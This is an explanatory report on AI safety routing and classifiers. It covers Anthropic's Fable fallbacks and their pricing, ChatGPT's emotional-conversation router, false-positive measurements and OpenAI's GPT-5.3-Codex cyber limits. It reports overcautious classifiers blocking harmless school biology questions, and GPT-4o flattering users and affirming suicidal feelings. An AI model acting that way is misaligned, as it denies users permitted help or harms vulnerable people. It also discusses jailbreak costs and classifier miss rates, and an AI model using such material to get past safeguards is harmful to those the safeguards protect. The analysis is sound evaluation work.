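- It charges separately for the fallback model's answer, at that model's rate.

The category can greatly affect the bill. Suppose the toxicologist's conversation contains 20,000 tokens and Opus 5 writes a 1,000-token answer. At the prices in Anthropic's release notes, ignoring discounts for stored text, Fable 5.1's refusal costs 20 cents and the Opus 5 answer costs 12.5 cents. A cybersecurity question of the same length would cost only 12.5 cents, for the answer from Opus 4.8, which has the same prices as Opus 5.

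Long conversations create another cost. Anthropic can keep a processed copy of a conversation, or cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess all of it for each message. Each model needs its own cache, and creating one costs more than reading one. At the launch prices The Decoder listed, storing 100,000 tokens for Opus 4.8 for five minutes cost 62.5 cents, while reading them from an existing cache cost 5 cents.

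Anthropic refunds the difference through a fallback credit, so the developer pays as if the conversation had been with the second model from the start. The API applies the credit automatically when it handles the retry. Developers who write their own retry have to claim it within five minutes and send the same prompt again. The credit isn't available on Haiku 5.5.

Anthropic says it charges for some refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. An attacker may need a very large number of attempts to find a jailbreak, and would pay nothing for the failed ones if refusals were free. But the charge is small. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, 198,000 failed attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $1,980. That might discourage a casual attacker, but is unlikely to discourage a company trying to copy the model. Refusals, including free ones, now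 also count towards customers' request limits, which slows down automated attacks.

Anthropic chose the three paid categories because, as of September 2026, it measured few false positives in them. Its API documentation refers to "low volumes" of false positives, while its help pages say that these categories have the lowest false-positive rates. These claims differ, because a category with few flags could have a low volume of mistakes even if a large share of its flags were wrong. Either way, a biologist whose legitimate question is flagged pays for both Fable's refusal and the answer from Opus.

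## What did ChatGPT's safety router do with emotional conversations?

In late September 2025, ChatGPT began sending some emotional messages to a different model from the one the user had selected. OpenAI designed this router for conversations in which the user may be in danger, whereas Anthropic's fallbacks mainly guard against users who might harm other people, for instance with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

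### The lawsuits and OpenAI's plan

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The company showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their preferences, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. The resulting model often mirrored and encouraged users. After an update in spring 2025, it flattered them so much that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, according to an earlier Decoder report. OpenAI withdrew that update.

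By September 2025, OpenAI was facing a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. One allegation was that the chatbot had offered to help him write a suicide note, according to heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) describes the router as a response to this and other incidents in which ChatGPT had validated users' delusions.

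On September 2, OpenAI published a 120-day plan that included routing conversations with signs of acute distress, adding parental controls and making emergency services easier to reach.

OpenAI chose reasoning models for these conversations because they spend longer working through the context before they answer. A question about the maximum dose of a medicine, for example, is routine from a carer but alarming from someone who wrote an hour earlier that they didn't want to live. OpenAI had also trained its reasoning models with a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the safety rules and how to reason about them. In OpenAI's tests, these models applied the rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate. However, they take longer to reply.

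### The discovery of gpt-5-chat-safety

On September 27, a user on X published technical records showing that some ChatGPT messages were being answered by gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. This also happened to people who had selected GPT-4o, according to a Bleeping Computer report relayed by the technology site dev.ua. Other users confirmed similar results. The Decoder reported that there seemed to be a second hidden model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, for prompts that might be asking for something illegal.

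Turley (2025), OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, responded the next day, confirming that OpenAI had started testing a "new safety routing system". He wrote that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. He didn't mention gpt-5-chat-safety by name, but it fits his description of the GPT-5 version.

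Many users saw this as a change from what OpenAI had said earlier, because "sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than acute distress. OpenAI's plan did allow for a broader rule, since the company had promised to route "some sensitive conversations" and gave signs of acute distress as an example. But few readers of that plan would have expected it to apply to a friendly remark, and heise online found it unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch.

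### What one user's records show

Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* and published the underlying data. The user who ran the tests had given the chatbot a persona called Nexus and often addressed it by that name.

The evidence comes from technical data attached to the replies. In the rerouted exchanges, one field identifies the model as gpt-5-chat-safety. Two others record that automatic switching was on and that the "autoswitcher" had determined which model answered. This is good evidence that OpenAI's system switched models and that the user wasn't just imagining a change of tone.

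Some of the messages that triggered the router were cheerful and showed no sign of distress. One was "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus." Another asked how Nexus's views differed from those of the underlying language model.

Lex also compared two requests to summarise an earlier reply. GPT-5 responded to "Distil that last reply for me," but gpt-5-chat-safety responded to "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." Lex calls this an A/B test, a comparison in which only one thing changes, and concludes that the personal framing caused the switch.

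That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The second message adds praise and a name, and words the instruction differently. The two messages presumably came at different points in the conversation, after different replies. If the classifier also read the earlier messages, any of these differences could have caused the switch. A proper test would be to send the same conversation many times, with and without the affectionate words, and count how often the model switched.

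Lex goes further and describes the router as a moderator of "para-social" relationships, meaning one-sided attachments like those of fans to celebrities. The data can't establish that, because they come from one user with one unusual persona and Lex picked out the rerouted messages as examples. Lex also used DeepSeek V3.1, a language model, to analyse the data and sort the messages by intent. The labels are guesses about why OpenAI's classifier flagged the messages, since the fields that Lex cites as evidence contain no risk category or score from the classifier.

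The analysis also gives no useful estimate of how often the router acted. The 48 exchanges came from someone who was deliberately testing the system, and most people don't talk to ChatGPT that way, so even a full count of switches wouldn't show how often they happened in ordinary use.

Lex had also selected GPT-5 Auto, which lets ChatGPT choose between models, and so had agreed to some switching, though not to this kind. The reports from GPT-4o users are better evidence that the router overrode a user's choice of a specific model.

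A mismatch between model names can also have other causes, such as a usage limit. In the 2026 OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a translator wrote that their exported data named GPT-5.5 Thinking as the selected model but GPT-5.4 Thinking as the one that had answered every message. OpenAI's support staff had not explained the mismatch. Since the switch affected every message, a fault or a capacity problem seems at least as likely as a safety classifier. Lex's records are more informative because the identifier contains the word "safety".

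### What users objected to

Users couldn't turn the router off, and it wasn't clear to them when it had acted. Many were paying for access to a particular model. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the model picker "basically UI theater", and compares the experience to watching television with parental controls on in a house with no children. Lex objected that the router was justified as a response to acute distress but treated everyone it flagged as a possible crisis case. Two weeks earlier, Altman had promised to "treat our adult users like adults".

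Lex also argued that giving customers a different model from the one they selected could be deceptive under Australian consumer law, though this is one user's legal opinion.

Turley answered some of these complaints in his statement. He said that routing applied to one message at a time, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Switching for a single message is less disruptive than Anthropic's approach, in which the Claude apps stay on the fallback model until the user changes it. But in a long personal conversation the router might act repeatedly, so the user would get replies in two different styles. A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes a similar problem. The user kept getting GPT-5 replies in the middle of GPT-4o conversations and said they changed the tone and depth of emotional and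 creative writing.

The unwanted replies in that complaint were labeled "GPT‑5 used", so at least one person could see that the model had changed, though not why. This partly conflicts with The Decoder's report that users weren't notified and had to ask.

Telling users about a switch only when they ask is a weak form of disclosure, because they have to suspect a switch before they can ask about it. The router also handles each message separately, so the model that answers the question may not be the one that wrote the earlier reply. Lex's examples suggest that asking about the chatbot's own nature could also trigger a switch.

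Turley didn't address the lack of an opt-out. A reasonable argument against offering one is that people strongly attached to GPT-4o may be both the most likely to turn the router off and the most likely to need it. How convincing this is depends on how accurately the classifier identifies people at risk, because someone who gets a different model for saying "that's amazing" is inconvenienced by the safeguard without benefiting from it.

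### The move to GPT-5 Instant

On October 3, OpenAI began routing the sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model that answered most ordinary questions, if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without extended reasoning. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better, calm conversations down and point people to crisis services. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it now did "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on sensitive questions. It could also reply faster. Users who had picked a reasoning model presumably stayed on it.

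After a month, OpenAI had dropped its preference for reasoning models. The new arrangement changed less for people on GPT-5 Auto, since GPT-5 Instant probably answered many of their messages already. It mattered most to people who had chosen an older model such as GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, compares test results for the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5 Instant. The tests don't include GPT-5 Thinking, so they can't confirm that GPT-5 Instant had caught up with it.

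For each test, OpenAI gave both versions a set of difficult prompts, and another language model checked whether each reply broke OpenAI's rules. Two of the test sets were new, one on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and the other on signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The table shows the share of replies that passed.

| Test set | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
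| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: user seeks instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The gains on the new sets are very large, but OpenAI built these sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. The August version was therefore bound to score poorly, and almost any different model might have done better on those prompts. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The update also lowered accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 46% to 44%.

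### What the 65–80% improvement measures

OpenAI's best-known figure from this period, a 65% to 80% drop in unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations, describes the updated model, not the router. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists rerouting separately, alongside crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks.

OpenAI estimates that, in real traffic, the update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health and by about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance, compared with the August 15 version of GPT-5. OpenAI counted a reply as unsatisfactory if it did not fully comply with the company's written guides to good and bad behaviour in such conversations.

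OpenAI also reports a 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm, but credits it to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. Rerouting may have contributed, but OpenAI doesn't separate the effects, so nobody outside the company can tell how much.

OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to judge it, so the results show that the model learned to behave as OpenAI wanted, but not whether this helped users.

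A comparison by clinicians gives better evidence about the router, though it wasn't designed to test it. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health conversations, some from the new GPT-5 and some from older models. Compared with GPT-4o, the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The router made roughly the same switch when it sent a GPT-4o user's message to GPT-5 Instant. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the new model did better in all three areas.

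This benefit exists only when the conversation is difficult, and OpenAI's estimates suggest that few are. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages, signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05%, and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.03%. OpenAI compares finding such messages to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It made this comparison to explain its measurements, but a router has the same problem. Such false alarms could account for some of Lex's cheerful examples.

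The router may also have been working as intended. OpenAI treats attachment to the chatbot as a risk in its own right. It trains the updated model to thank users who say they prefer talking to AI over people, and then to encourage them to spend time with others. On October 27, OpenAI also added a section to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, to discourage replies that could isolate users or make them dependent. If the router's classifier looked for attachment too, a fond message to Nexus might have matched its rules.

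But OpenAI's guide distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A single compliment is poor evidence of such an attachment. OpenAI hasn't published the rules its router used, so Lex's examples could be classifier errors or the result of a deliberately broad policy.

### Risk that builds up over time

The router that Turley described worked message by message, but signs of danger often build up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, announced changes meant to address this. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a long conversation, so that it would answer an ordinary-looking request more carefully if earlier messages made the request worrying. The work covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

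OpenAI also introduced what it calls safety summaries, which are short factual notes about warning signs in earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them when a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says it doesn't use them to personalise ordinary chats.

These changes affect what the model knows and how it responds, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention sending messages to another model. Keeping the same model avoids a sudden change of voice in the middle of a painful conversation, but it also makes the safeguard harder to detect, because the model identifier stays the same.

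In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in long conversations rose by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, had information from earlier conversations, its safe responses rose by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

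The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken note about someone's state of mind could affect how ChatGPT treats them in a later conversation. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference in ordinary chats between responses written with the summaries and those written without them.

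### The end of GPT-4o

By the time of those changes, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the dispute, from ChatGPT. It did so on February 13, 2026, although business customers could use the model inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use it through the API.

OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered the warmth people had liked in it. The company also promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" and said it was working on a version of ChatGPT for adults, supported by a system that predicts which users are under 18.

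The Wall Street Journal found another reason for GPT-4o's retirement, The Decoder reported. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they struggled to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. If that account is right, the router had not solved the problem to their satisfaction. In the week before the retirement, a California judge ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. They involved ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed another person. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o.

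Some users believed the model had helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. A petition against the retirement gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss*. The lawsuits and these accounts don't show how often the model helped or harmed people.

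After GPT-4o's retirement, every message in users' old GPT-4o conversations would go to a newer model, not just the messages the router selected.

OpenAI has published little about distress routing since then. The October 2025 entry is the last one on the subject in its model release notes up to August 2026. That entry names GPT-5 Instant as the destination, but OpenAI has since retired that model from ChatGPT, on the same day as GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna started answering ordinary chats in October 2026, but that announcement doesn't mention distress.

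The clearest sign that safety switching continues is in a help article from the GPT-6 period, where OpenAI tells Plus and Pro subscribers that the fast "Instant" setting won't move complex requests to a higher thinking level, but that "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety." Another version of the article omits this sentence, and it isn't clear which version is newer. It's also unclear from the sentence whether "safety" includes emotional conversations or which model would take over.

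## How often do safety routers misfire, and how can anyone check?

OpenAI's comparison with screening for a rare disease applies to any safety classifier. In an invented example, a chat service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It will probably catch all 10 but also flag about 5,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 500 is correct.

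Even a classifier that made a tenth as many of these mistakes would flag about 500 harmless requests for those 10 harmful ones. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common the harm is. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the original classifier in the example were looking for those messages, about 9% of its flags would be correct.

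The error rate also looks different to users, because few of them send only one request. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in a session of ten harmless requests is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

For a coding agent that makes 100 requests, it is about 39%.

Real errors are not independent, because people tend to stay on one subject and a flagged message remains in the conversation, where it can trigger the classifier again. Errors therefore affect fewer sessions than the formula predicts, but recur within those sessions. An average can hide this. If 1% of requests are about biology, and the classifier wrongly flags half of those and nothing else, the overall error rate is 0.5%, and most users never see a flag, but a biology student sees one on about half of their biology questions.

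### What the published rates count

A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Anthropic's best-known figures for Fable 5 measure other things, as does a more recent figure for Fable 5.1 that Logan Kelly quotes in a September 2026 post for the software company Waxell.

| Figure | What it counts | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% (Anthropic, June 2026) | Sessions in which the safeguards triggered | All Fable 5 sessions |
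| About 85% lower (Anthropic, August 2026) | Biology-related fallbacks | Biology-related fallbacks before the update |
| About 60% lower (Anthropic, quoted by Kelly) | Interventions by the cyber safeguards per Claude Code session | The previous Fable 5 safeguards |

The 5% figure includes correct flags as well as mistakes, and it counts sessions, which vary in length. If every session had one request, the classifiers would have flagged up to 5% of requests. With ten requests per session, the rate would be about 0.5%, and with 100 it would be about 0.05%, again assuming requests are flagged independently. Anthropic didn't say how long the sessions were.

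The 85% figure also doesn't show how much of the drop in fallbacks came from fewer false positives. Suppose Fable 5 had 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update, 100 of them for requests that Anthropic wanted to block, and 150 after it, a drop of 85%. If the new classifier still flags all 100 of those requests, false positives have fallen from 900 to 50. But if it misses half of them, false positives have fallen only to 100, and 50 risky requests have reached Fable.

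People can easily read too much into such numbers. Anthropic promised Claude Code users "around 60% fewer interventions per session". Kelly's post later describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim because some of the interventions removed may have been correct.

### Misfires on school biology

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, anonymous test, compared how often Fable 5's classifiers blocked harmless questions in eight academic subjects. A user sent 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, to Fable 5, each in a separate Claude Code session. The classifiers blocked 43 of them. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions.

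| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Another was about how long muscles take to restore phosphocreatine, a chemical they use for energy, after hard exercise. The classifier blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions, where overcaution might be easier to defend.

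The overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on the mix of subjects the tester chose. A test with more philosophy questions would have produced a lower rate. Fifteen questions per subject is also a small sample, and even a result of 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 80%. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between biology and mathematics.

The result for computer security is harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that nearly all of the cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, the testing company, were refused, while none were refused in this test. The anonymous report suggests that the classifier may respond to code and practical instructions but not to textbook concepts. If so, two honest testers could publish opposite conclusions about the same classifier.

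Other reports are anecdotal. NDTV Profit reported that when Fable 5 returned on July 1, users posted screenshots of flagged questions about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, mitochondria, and the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The notice they received warned that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work. People post the failures that annoy them, so screenshots can show that a type of error happens but not how often. Lex's 48 exchanges with ChatGPT have the same limitation.

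The cyber classifier that Anthropic added for the July return blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged the increase but gave no figure.

### The August 2026 biology update

Many of these flags were intentional, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. The margin makes the classifiers more likely to catch disguised dangerous requests, and a minor jailbreak may only give access to harmless material within it. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

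Biology seemed to need a large safety margin because useful and dangerous work can look the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A capable attacker can describe a weapons project in the same terms. In Anthropic's assessments, Fable 5 could give such an attacker significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere, so the company decided that frustrating biologists was the lesser harm.

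To narrow the range of requests that triggered the classifier, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution. It described the harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. After retraining, it checked that the classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful requests and on dual-use research, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

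Fable 5 can now answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and biology coursework, and it can give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so a toxicologist may see almost no improvement. Anthropic concedes that this routing makes Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

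Anthropic published no false-negative rate for the old classifier or the new one, so people outside the company can't tell how the update affected security. The word "generally" allows for some misses, and the safety argument for the update depends on how often they occur.

It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". It also says the cyber classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests out of caution. Because Anthropic means to block these requests, they may not count as false positives, though the programmers who sent them would presumably consider them mistakes. Under this definition, a company could lower its official error rate by widening the range of requests it means to block.

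### Why a result on one dataset may not carry over

Even if a provider published its false-positive and false-negative rates, they would describe the requests in its test, and next month's requests may be different. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how much this can affect a safety router.

For each request, the routers in the study estimate how likely each model in a pool is to give a harmful answer, then pick the model with the lowest estimate. Unlike Anthropic's routers, they use no flag and no designated fallback model.

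The main dataset came from HELM Safety, a public benchmark. It has 393 requests for harmful content in seven categories, with answers from 44 models. Two AI judges had already graded the answers, and Bhatti and Vaddina combined their verdicts. The basic router made its estimates from the words in the request.

They split the requests in two ways. In a random split, the router trained on the same categories it was tested on. In the other split, they kept whole categories out of the training data, so the router was tested on kinds of requests it had never seen. This second situation, called distribution shift, is more realistic for a safeguard because attackers look for requests that its designers didn't expect.

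The router's predictions were much worse for new categories of request than for familiar ones. Bhatti and Vaddina measured them with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The router scored 0.856 on familiar categories and 0.651 on new ones. It could learn which familiar kinds of request each model handled badly, but that knowledge was of limited use for new kinds.

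The router produced fewer harmful answers than the best single model in the pool when the categories were familiar, by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points on average, but it did worse than that model on new categories, whatever the size of the pool.

That comparison is unfair to the router, though, because a company has to choose a single model using the data it already has, before it can know which will be best. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore also compared the router with the model that had done best on the training data. The table shows the share of harmful answers on new categories.

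| Models in the pool | Best single model, picked with hindsight | Single model picked in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The hindsight column is the "false floor" of the title. In each part of the test, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers, but a company could not have known beforehand which one to use.

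The router did slightly better on average than the model picked in advance, but the median difference was zero. After tuning, it nearly always sent every request to a single model. Choosing that model accounted for at least 98% of the average gain, so very little came from treating different requests differently, which is the purpose of a router.

Picking the comparison model with hindsight can mathematically only make a router look worse, but how much worse is uncertain and varied widely between datasets. With two models and new categories, the advantage of hindsight was 4.5 percentage points on the main HELM dataset, 0.5 on the AIR-Bench benchmark and 0.2 on the HarmBench benchmark. Only three of the seven safety datasets passed the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance for a larger effect under shift. Even on HELM, a single category, copyright, accounted for much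 of the result. Bhatti and Vaddina also predicted the size of the effect on AIR-Bench before measuring it, and their prediction was wrong.

If no one can predict from one dataset to the next how much new kinds of request will hurt a classifier's performance, a good result on a provider's own test set is weak evidence about requests outside it. Bhatti and Vaddina didn't test a classifier like the one for Fable's biology questions. But that classifier also learned from examples based on a written list of topics, so it could plausibly handle the harmless uses Anthropic thought to include and still misfire on others.

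They also found that the model with the lowest harm among the 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A company that tested only for harmful answers would have chosen this model without learning that it turned away more ordinary users.

### When a score mixes two models

A more basic difficulty for outside testers is knowing which model they tested. Interconnects pointed out at launch that Fable 5's published benchmark scores "aren't necessarily the scores that the public will get", because Opus 4.8 would answer some of the prompts.

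A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on how the tester treats blocked questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Vals AI let Opus answer the questions that Fable's classifiers had blocked. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI's overall index barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who saw only that index would have missed the drop on GPQA Diamond.

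The two GPQA scores show what a customer gets with fallback turned on and without it. Neither measures Fable's knowledge of science, because the higher score includes Opus's answers and the lower one counts blocked questions as wrong.

Agents' Last Exam reports that Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus took over. The flagged tasks might simply have been harder, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable had completed alone and 24.0% of the full set, which suggests that the flagged ones weren't harder for every model.

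A test can make this separation only if it records which model answered. Inspect, a tool for running AI evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), now does so. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that for each answer, Inspect stores the model the tester requested, the model that replied, and the number of requests the fallback model handled. Inspect also detects answers under sticky routing, which involve no new refusal. A tester can then list every task that involved a fallback and score those tasks separately.

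Unless the tester turns on fallback or sets Inspect to report refusals as errors, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary answer. The refusal usually scores zero, so in the results it looks exactly like a task that the model attempted and failed. Inspect's fallback option works only through Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, Inspect ignores the setting and shows a warning, so the same test of the same model could produce a different score there.

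UK AISI reports that when a fallback succeeds, the API doesn't return the category of the original refusal. Anthropic's documentation describes a marker that includes the category, so one of these accounts may be out of date. If the category is missing, a tester can count the fallbacks but can't tell whether the biology or cyber classifier caused them. Inspect's cost estimates can then be too low, because Anthropic charges for refusals in only some categories.

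Even with a complete record of which requests a classifier flagged, calculating a false-positive rate requires someone to judge whether those requests were harmless. Outsiders can do this for their own test questions, as the anonymous tester did with MMLU, but only the provider can do it for real traffic.

### What providers would need to publish

For outsiders to work out how often a safety router misfires, a provider would need to release these figures for each category of risk:

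- The share of harmless requests that the classifier flagged, with a statement of who judged them harmless and whether requests in the safety margin count as mistakes.
- The share of harmful requests that it missed, including on kinds of request that were absent from its training data.
- The share of flags that reviewers found to be correct, and how many flags they reviewed.
- The number of requests, sessions and users affected, and the typical length of a session. These would show whether the errors are spread thinly or fall repeatedly on the same people.
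- The rates for groups such as students, clinicians, biologists and programmers, since an average across all users can hide a classifier that fails one group almost every time.
- How many flagged requests another model answered, and how many got no answer.
- The date of each measurement and the version of the classifier, because a provider can retrain a classifier without changing the name of the chat model.

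## Why must unverified users accept limits on cybersecurity and biology?

Ordinary users can't switch off OpenAI's or Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and turning off Claude's automatic switching doesn't lift a block. Both companies relax some limits for people and organisations that prove who they are and explain their work.

### The argument for compulsory limits

Defenders and attackers often need the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send this to fix the weaknesses, but someone who had stolen the code could send the same request.

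Biology has the same problem. Anthropic argues that capable attackers could exploit it, citing the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several governments probably have offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is evidence that such attackers exist, but not that they use chatbots. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found examples where its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the claim met some scepticism.

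A provider can't see a user's intent directly, but it has some evidence of it in the rest of the conversation, the commands a coding agent runs and the account's history. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls context "extremely helpful" for telling defensive work from attacks. But users supply most of that context themselves, and an attacker can invent an employer and a signed contract. Providers can therefore use context to catch careless attackers more reliably than to confirm that a user is honest.

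If anyone could turn off the limits on cybersecurity and biology with a setting, attackers would turn them off too. These limits protect people who never agreed to the risk, whereas ChatGPT's distress router mainly protects the user. This is a strong argument against letting everyone opt out, but it doesn't rule out an opt-out with conditions.

It also doesn't show that any particular limit is worth its cost. Suppose a share p of the requests in some category come from attackers. Let H be the average extra harm when an attacker gets the stronger model's answer instead of the fallback model's, and c the average cost to an honest user of losing the stronger answer. The limit does more good than harm if

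pH > (1 − p)c

If one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, H has to be about 100,000 times as large as c. Help with a pathogen that could kill thousands of people might meet this threshold. Help with a well-known software flaw probably wouldn't, since an attacker could find it elsewhere. Nobody has good figures for p or H, so the companies rely on tests of what each model can do. They therefore restrict their strongest models most and let weaker ones answer many of the same questions.

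H also changes over time. OpenAI expected many models with strong cyber skills to become widely available soon, including open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. An attacker who can use one of these models gains less from getting past OpenAI's limits, so the case for each limit weakens as other models catch up.

### How OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.

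OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it couldn't rule it out. It imposed the limits as a precaution because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass its thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In one test, on simulated computer networks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But when the security company Irregular tested it on multi-stage attacks using CyScenarioBench, it solved none of the challenges.

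The company sorted requests into three groups:

- Low-risk dual-use requests have legitimate or educational purposes but could plausibly support an attack.
- High-risk dual-use requests involve work such as complex exploits or large-scale scanning, without malware deployment or other destructive behaviour.
- Harmful actions include stealing passwords, copying out private data or damaging other people's systems.

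A fast classifier first checked whether a conversation concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a second model identified which group, if any, the content belonged to. OpenAI tested the second model on deliberately difficult examples labelled by experts. It caught 77.8% of the prompts in the two more serious groups, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged belonged there. For the chat model's replies, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%, so about three-quarters of the flagged replies were false alarms. OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests. The rates would differ for ordinary traffic, since most of it is easier to classify.

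According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, when the monitors judged a request high-risk, the company rerouted it to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, but warned that the monitors might also flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Users could report mistakes with a feedback command.

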